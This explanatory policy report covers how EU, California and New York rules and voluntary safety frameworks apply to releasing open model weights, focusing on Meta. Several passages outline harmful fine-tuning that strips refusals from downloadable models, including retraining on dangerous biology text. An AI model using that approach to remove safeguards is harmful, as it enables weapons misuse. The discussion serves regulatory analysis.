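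Even without an agreement, a company could promise to keep a dangerous model's weights private at least until someone else publishes an equally dangerous one. This would reassure rivals that they could wait without losing their position, and it would stop two companies from each citing the other's expected release to justify its own. But the company would need to compare the models' dangerous abilities after fine-tuning, because a rival model's higher score on a coding benchmark doesn't show that it would help as much in making a weapon.

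## What does the law require of developers that release weights?

Neither the European Union nor California bans a company from publishing a capable model's weights. Both require large developers to assess the most severe risks and report on them. The EU goes further by letting its officials test a model and order changes. It exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, except for their most advanced models.

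The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as large language models, since 2 August 2025. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if Meta uploads a model to Hugging Face, Meta is the provider, not Hugging Face. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

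### The EU's exemption for open models

Every provider has to write a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers also have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU have to appoint a representative there.

A provider doesn't have to meet the documentation duties or appoint a representative if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the model's design and use. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data, because weights reveal little about that data.

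A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The exemption rests on the idea that openness already provides transparency, but publishing a model's weights doesn't establish how dangerous it is or make it safer, so it can't replace these duties.

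The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Meta's framework. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, Muse Spark Open would reach the EU threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large recent model. Llama 3.1 405B was well above it, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations according to Meta's paper on the model. But Meta released that model before the duties began, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

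Smaller models can stay below the threshold even if they learned from much larger ones. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, would have to be trained on at least 56 trillion tokens to reach it. Meta distilled Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark. Under the guidelines, a developer needn't count the computing power it used to train the larger model, but it must count the computing power it used to generate private training data for the smaller one.

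### How commercial terms affect the exemption

A licence counts as open source under the Act only if anyone can freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence, including:

- a ban on commercial use
- a requirement for additional permission above a certain number of users
- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for specific uses

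The Llama licences don't qualify for the exemption because the largest companies need Meta's permission. The licence for Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify either, since larger hosting businesses need a separate agreement. If that model poses systemic risk, the exemption wouldn't apply under any licence. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify.

The Commission is more tolerant of safety terms than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition requires licences to allow use for any purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on helping terrorists would probably meet these conditions. It is less certain that Meta's ban on military use of Llama would, because Meta grants exceptions case by case.

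A developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then brings the model into the EU as part of a product, that company takes on the provider's duties. Meta's EU restriction on some Llama image models is probably not a clear enough exclusion, because products built on them can still be sold to Europeans. Meta would therefore remain the provider.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

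Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification as a sign of such a change. If the person can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

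Few people who fine-tune a model come close to this limit. Training Muse Spark Open on 300 million tokens of dangerous biology, about as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take roughly 7.6 × 10^19 operations, about 44,000 times less than the limit. Someone who did this could publish the result without becoming a provider under the compute test, but the test is only indicative, and the Commission could argue that the risk had changed significantly.

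The Commission set the limit because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals. For open weights, it makes sense to give the original provider this duty, because Meta can test the effects of smaller modifications before release and no regulator could track everyone who makes them.

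A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on the additional safety duties.

### The Code of Practice and published weights

The Act describes the safety duties only in broad terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk.

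A signatory has to write a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before releasing the model. The framework defines measurable levels of risk based mainly on a model's capabilities, including at least one level the model hasn't reached. It also sets out the safeguards for each level and gives the company's estimate of when its models will reach the next one. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives an unredacted copy.

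A developer may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must account for tests that underestimate the model's abilities, improvements made after testing, and people getting around the safeguards. Meta's framework has no explicit safety margin, and all three problems are worse for open weights.

The rule on safeguards is also demanding for open releases, because safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. Refusals that disappear after an hour of retraining might be enough for a hosted model but would be hard to defend for a downloadable one. Samwald and colleagues list delaying the release of weights as a possible safeguard.

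After a release, the company has to monitor how the model behaves and what people do with it. Several of the suggested methods, such as watching software repositories and public forums or collecting reports of misuse, work without access to private copies. The company also has to give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the ordinary version's weights doesn't meet this requirement if the company has an unreleased version with fewer safeguards.

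If a risk becomes unacceptable, the Code requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. These steps don't affect private copies of open weights, as the WizardLM-2 case showed. The Code is stricter before release, when the company must ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable".

A developer's duty to protect weights against theft ends once it publishes them. The duty also doesn't apply to a closed model that is less capable than one people can already download. This exemption is reasonable if a thief would gain nothing new, but it doesn't specify how to compare models that are strong in different areas.

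A signatory can simplify its assessment if a new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Another company's recent model can serve as the reference only if the signatory knows it in detail and it has gone through a full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. An open model doesn't qualify just because it is widely used and has not yet been linked to a catastrophe.

Serious incidents have deadlines that run from the moment the company learns of its model's involvement:

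| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer that cannot monitor private copies of its model may learn of an incident long after it happens. The Code therefore has signatories look through police reports, news and social media, and tell outsiders how to report incidents to them.

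### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, all of which publish some weights, had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI were not on the list.

METR found that Mistral hasn't published a framework, but regulators may have one that the public hasn't seen. As a signatory, Mistral has to give the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk, but it has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

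Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also thought it would hold back advanced AI development in Europe and hurt European companies that build on it.

The complaint about scope has some basis, because the Code is much more specific than the Act. For example, the Act requires a provider to evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks, but the detailed rules on safety margins and free access for outside evaluators come from the Code. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because signing is voluntary and the Commission promises more legal certainty to signatories than to companies that choose their own method.

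Meta gave up this convenience by refusing to sign the Code, but it still has the same legal duties. The European Commission expects a non-signatory to report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. It suggests comparing the measures with the Code and explaining any gaps. Non-signatories may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, and they can't cite compliance with the Code to argue for a smaller fine. Meta could submit its own framework as part of its evidence, but it would have to show that the framework is adequate.

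### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Pre-release evaluation is the most useful of these powers for open weights, because a recall after release reaches few copies.

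The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One set, on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

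By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 links these replies to safety and security, whereas Mondaq reports that the more than 30 companies received the questions about training data. The Commission hadn't named the recipients, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Meta was among them. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission hadn't fined any open-weight developer or ordered one to recall a model.

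The first year may bring few large fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more orders to correct problems, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt companies more than a fine. Such an order would threaten a business selling access to Muse Spark Open in Europe, but would have little effect on someone running a private copy to plan an attack.

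Companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect the model's provider of breaking the rules. For instance, a hospital software company could report that Meta had withheld information it needed about a model. Members of the public can't use the Commission's general complaints tool to report breaches of these rules. Employees and contractors of model providers can report anonymously through a separate channel.

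### California, New York and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is over $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators.

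They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for Meta and far less than 3% of its worldwide turnover.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open release. But the law doesn't require additional tests before such a release, and its rule on securing weights applies only to weights that haven't been released. Some strong open models, possibly including Muse Spark Open, may also fall below the law's compute threshold.

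New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

At the federal level, Meta signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta's April framework already describes internal controls and board oversight, but it doesn't promise an external audit. If Meta carries out the accord, the external auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedures before releasing weights.

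### How Meta's framework compares

Several provisions that Meta added in April 2026 resemble the Code or SB 53 closely:

| Subject | Meta's April 2026 framework | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Every 12 months, or sooner if its adequacy or Meta's adherence is materially undermined | Nearly the same wording | At least once a year |
| Changes | Published with a justification in a change log | Change log with reasons | Material changes published with a justification within 30 days |
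| Risk report | In a timely manner around deployment | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Published before or at release |
| Internal use | Summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | Description of use in developing other models | Regular summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Critical ones reported "as appropriate" | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
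| Resources for safety staff | Human, financial and computational | The same three, plus access to information | Not specified |
| Employee reports | Confidential or anonymous, with updates and protection from retaliation | No retaliation | Anonymous channel at large developers, with monthly updates and protection from retaliation |

Two other passages in Meta's framework are especially close to SB 53. Meta sets its compute threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is essentially the same formula as in SB 53. Meta also promises employees a way to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which closely matches the wording of California's whistleblower protection.

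These similarities don't prove that the law caused the changes. Meta announced the rewrite as a response to more capable and personalised AI. Companies' safety frameworks may also have influenced the laws, since companies were writing them before the laws required them. Still, Meta wrote in the framework that "evolving regulatory requirements" could determine when it publishes further reports, so it at least had regulation in mind.

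Meta's framework differs most from the Code in the risks it covers. The Code requires signatories to assess radiological risks, nuclear risks and large-scale harmful manipulation. Meta treats the first two as emerging areas for research and doesn't list manipulation among its catastrophic risks. If Meta relied on this framework to show that it complies with the Act, it would probably have to explain these gaps.

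On fine-tuning, however, Meta matches the Code well and goes beyond what California requires. It promises to run a worst-case fine-tuning test before an open release, which is the clearest sign that it did more than copy the legal minimum.

### What if a company follows a weak framework faithfully?

Suppose Meta's tests show that a model could help novices make a biological weapon after about $100,000 worth of retraining. Its executives decide that few attackers could afford this, rate the remaining risk as moderate and publish the weights. Meta's framework allows the executives to consider an attacker's costs, so they have arguably followed it.

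In California, the attorney general could act if Meta left out a required topic, broke its own rules or misled the public about the risk. If Meta disclosed its reasoning honestly, a bad judgement would be much harder to challenge under SB 53, because the statute doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. If a company promised never to publish a model scoring above 50% on a certain test, publishing one that scored 51% would break the promise, while a company that promised "acceptable" risk could dispute what the word means. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, although it also requires them to describe their thresholds.

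The European Commission wouldn't have to show that Meta broke its own framework, because the Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk. It could ask for the test results, retrain the model in its own evaluation and reject the argument about cost. It could then require better safeguards or fine Meta. But the Act doesn't define an acceptable probability of catastrophe either, so whether the risk was acceptable would still be a matter of judgement, and Meta could take the dispute to court.

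The European Commission's best opportunity to intervene is before the weights are released, because afterward it can penalize a bad decision but can't retrieve the copies. Meta has to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and the Commission encourages informal cooperation during training. But the AI Act doesn't generally require a company to wait for approval before publishing weights.

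## How much do these frameworks constrain what gets released?

Neither the EU nor California requires companies to get approval before publishing a model's weights, so the decision depends mainly on the company's own safety framework. Critics argue that these frameworks leave companies free to release almost anything. They make five main criticisms, and Meta's April 2026 rewrite of its framework addresses some much better than others.

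### Thresholds that few models reach

Stein-Perlman thought Meta's 2025 threshold for cyber outcomes was very high. The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta had defined its thresholds so narrowly that fewer of its models would need safeguards. The non-profit Future of Life Institute said in its winter 2025 safety index (reposted on a Chinese site as *FLI AI安全指数*) that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high.

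Meta can argue that the framework is only for catastrophes, that its other policies deal with lesser harms, and that a low threshold would apply to many models that people use mainly for ordinary programming or biology.

The 2026 rewrite largely addresses this objection. Meta rated Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 high for chemical and biological risk, so its models can reach the new threshold. But a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised Meta for narrowing which risks count. The new cyber outcomes support this criticism, because they require large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

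### Vague safeguards

Stein-Perlman also found Meta's 2025 safeguards unpromising, as far as Meta described them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies in general tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Most also hedge their commitments to major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

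Companies have a reasonable excuse for not specifying every defence in advance, since nobody can choose the right defence against an attack that doesn't exist yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes frameworks as agile and pragmatic, but notes that they often leave out why a company chose a threshold and how test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm.

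A company can specify the result its safeguards must achieve without fixing the methods. Meta moved in this direction in 2026, when it revised its framework to require validated safeguards and gave example refusal scores. But it didn't explain how much an 80% refusal rate reduces the risk, and people who download a model can train it to stop refusing. The revision therefore addresses the criticism that the framework is too vague more fully for hosted models than for open weights.

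### The developer as judge

Meta assesses its own models and decides whether they are safe enough to release. Scores from July 2025 in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) show where its first framework was weak. Meta got 75% for having a procedure for release decisions, but 10% for naming who was responsible for each risk and 0% for having an executive risk officer. Of the five companies scored, only Anthropic got more than 0% for having an executive risk officer.

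In its rewritten framework, Meta names two executives as the decision-makers. This makes it clearer who is responsible but adds little independence, because one reports to the other. A reviewer for the 2026 index also noted that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions.

The main argument for self-assessment is that nobody outside the company knows the model as well. Meta keeps some of the tests it uses for risk ratings away from the teams that train its models, so that they can't tune a model to pass. This helps guard against one kind of self-deception, but the same executives still interpret the results.

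Employees are often best placed to notice a bad decision, and Meta promises to protect those who report breaches of the framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The external auditor described in the White House accord could help more, if Meta appoints one with enough access and independence.

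### Freedom to rewrite the rules

The Future of Life Institute lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

xAI provides a sharper example. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, a model xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI hadn't formally adopted the draft, so it didn't break a binding promise, but outsiders lost the standard that would have shown a problem.

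Companies need to revise their frameworks. A rule written in early 2025 may rely on a test that every model now passes, and a company that could never change its rules would probably write weaker ones. Some of Meta's changes, including the worst-case fine-tuning test, made its framework stricter. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to publish change logs with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework.

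Meta's rewrite of its framework strengthens this criticism more than any other, even though Meta now has a change log. Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations". It also removed its stated intention to keep releasing models openly, and didn't record that removal in the log.

The Center for AI Policy wrote in 2025 that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its safety promises. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But the law gives them 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so a company could in principle loosen a rule, release the weights the next day and explain the change afterwards.

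### Thin published evidence

The 2025 framework contained little detail on how Meta would assess risk, and Meta then published almost no dangerous-capability results for Llama 4. Secrecy is partly justified, because a full account of the steps to a biological weapon, and of which ones a model can help with, would help an attacker, but that doesn't explain why Meta withheld an overall rating.

Since April 2026 Meta has published ratings, scores and comparisons with rivals for its closed Muse Spark models, including some unfavorable results. This is the clearest improvement under the rewrite. But the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models covered in its 2026 index, although Meta had run two such studies for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Meta also released the weights of Muse Spark Open before publishing its full evaluation report. So far, the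 most detailed evidence is about Meta's closed models, which it could still withdraw.

### How outside graders rate Meta

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies. They used 37 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. The evidence came from public sources and a company survey, which Meta answered.

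Stelling and colleagues, working at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, graded only the text of twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard, and firm promises score higher than discretionary ones.

| Developer | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 |
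|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.AI | D- | D- | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not scored |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | F | F | Not scored |
| G42 | Not graded | Not graded | 24% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | 18% |
| Nvidia | Not graded | Not graded | 16% |

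Meta's overall score in the Future of Life Institute's safety index has improved slowly. It was 0.65 out of 4.3 in the first edition, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. It rose to 1.06 in *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), 1.10 in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and 1.32 in July 2026. Meta also moved from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition, but it would have come fourth even with its old score because xAI and Z.AI both fell behind it.

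The overall grade covers much more than release decisions. For example, Meta's D- for current harms partly reflects its record on children's safety. The framework grade is more relevant here, and it rose from D+ to C- after the rewrite. Neither grade covers Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, but they scored its 2025 framework, not the rewrite. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the 2025 scoring, Meta did best of the twelve companies at describing how a model could lead to a catastrophe, with 41%, but got only 15% for governance. The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that impossible standards aren't the only reason for the low scores.

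### What a grade can miss

Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process works. A company can score well for defining a threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the model card its framework called for. A company with careful private procedures may score badly if it writes little down.

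The choice of evidence can change the result a lot. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a project by Stein-Perlman that also considers research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Graders' interests can matter too. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third in their scoring.

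These methods also weren't designed for open weights. Stelling and colleagues give credit for measures against model theft, which no longer help once the developer offers the model for download. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on whether their safeguards survive fine-tuning, but counts this under current harms, so it doesn't affect the framework grade.

### Has a framework ever held back a release of weights?

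No developer appears to have published a clear case of a framework constraining a release, in which the developer set a threshold, found that a model had crossed it, and then delayed, changed or cancelled the release of the weights for that reason. The table lists the closest cases, starting with those that have the strongest evidence of a framework's influence.

| Case | What the developer did | How strong is the evidence that a framework constrained the release? |
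|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI tested a harmfully fine-tuned version against its High threshold, then released the weights | Strong for the testing. None that it changed the decision to release |
| Muse Spark Open, 2026 | Meta added safety training and released the model later than it had suggested | Moderate for the training, since Meta cites criteria derived from its framework. Weak for the delay, which Meta didn't explain |
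| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Z.AI gave security partners access first and published the weights last | Moderate for safety concerns. Weak for a framework, since Z.AI had only co-written recommendations |
| Muse Spark, 2026 | Meta rated the model high and offered it only as a hosted service | Weak, because Zuckerberg had signalled a move towards closed models before the tests |
| Llama 2 34B, 2023 | Meta delayed the weights because it needed more time for red teaming | None. Meta had no framework yet |
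| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft withdrew the weights after its team missed a required toxicity test | None for a threshold. Microsoft enforced an internal testing rule after people had copied the model |

Muse Spark comes closest to meeting the first two conditions, because Meta had set a threshold and couldn't show that the model was below it. The framework then required safeguards before Meta could deploy the model even as a hosted service. But the case lacks evidence that Meta would otherwise have published the weights. If it had already decided to keep the model for its own products, the high rating changed the safeguards but not the form of release.

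The Llama 2 and WizardLM-2 cases show that a company can delay or withdraw weights for safety reasons without a framework. This makes it harder to credit a framework when a company that has one acts cautiously.

### Why a record of releases proves little

A company that releases every model it tests may have a weak framework, or its models may all be harmless. Suppose a weak framework allows every release, while a strict one blocks 90% of dangerous models and no harmless ones. If a company considers ten models for release and all are harmless, it will publish all ten under either framework.

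If each model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the strict framework would approve all ten about 83% of the time, so a record of ten approvals is almost as likely under a strict framework as under a weak one. If each model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, the strict framework would approve all ten only about 0.3% of the time, and the same record would be strong evidence that the framework is weak.

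| Chance that each model is dangerous | Chance that a strict framework approves all ten | Chance that a weak framework approves all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | (1 − 0.02 × 0.9)^10 ≈ 83% | 100% |
| 50% | (1 − 0.5 × 0.9)^10 ≈ 0.3% | 100% |

The early Llama models probably belong near the top of this table, so their releases are weak evidence of how Meta would treat a dangerous model. Meta's more recent decisions are much more informative because it gave Muse Spark high ratings. If Meta publishes the weights of a model it has rated high, outsiders can ask which safeguard reduced the risk and whether that safeguard still works after retraining.

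The public record also leaves out some of a framework's possible effects. A developer may drop a plan to release a model's weights before announcing it, or remove dangerous material from the training data because it expects the model to fail a test otherwise. Outsiders cannot credit the framework for these decisions unless the company discloses them.

### The case for frameworks that block nothing

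Defenders of frameworks can point to benefits that frameworks have even when they don't stop a release. The Center for AI Policy, despite its criticism, called Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession". Once a company has published its rules, employees can report a breach and journalists can compare its decisions with its promises.

Frameworks can also improve the evidence behind a decision. OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a threshold in its framework, and outside reviewers persuaded it to make the test harder. In its 2026 rewrite, Meta promises to report the time and resources that went into its evaluations and what access outside evaluators had. It also promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave and to test whether the model behaves that way. These details would help outsiders judge a reassuring result,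 especially if Meta published them before the weights.

But developers can test models without a framework, as Meta's studies of Llama 3.1 show, and Meta published little about Llama 4 even though it had a framework by then. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. The gpt-oss case fits this description well, because OpenAI improved its test without letting outsiders check its criteria.
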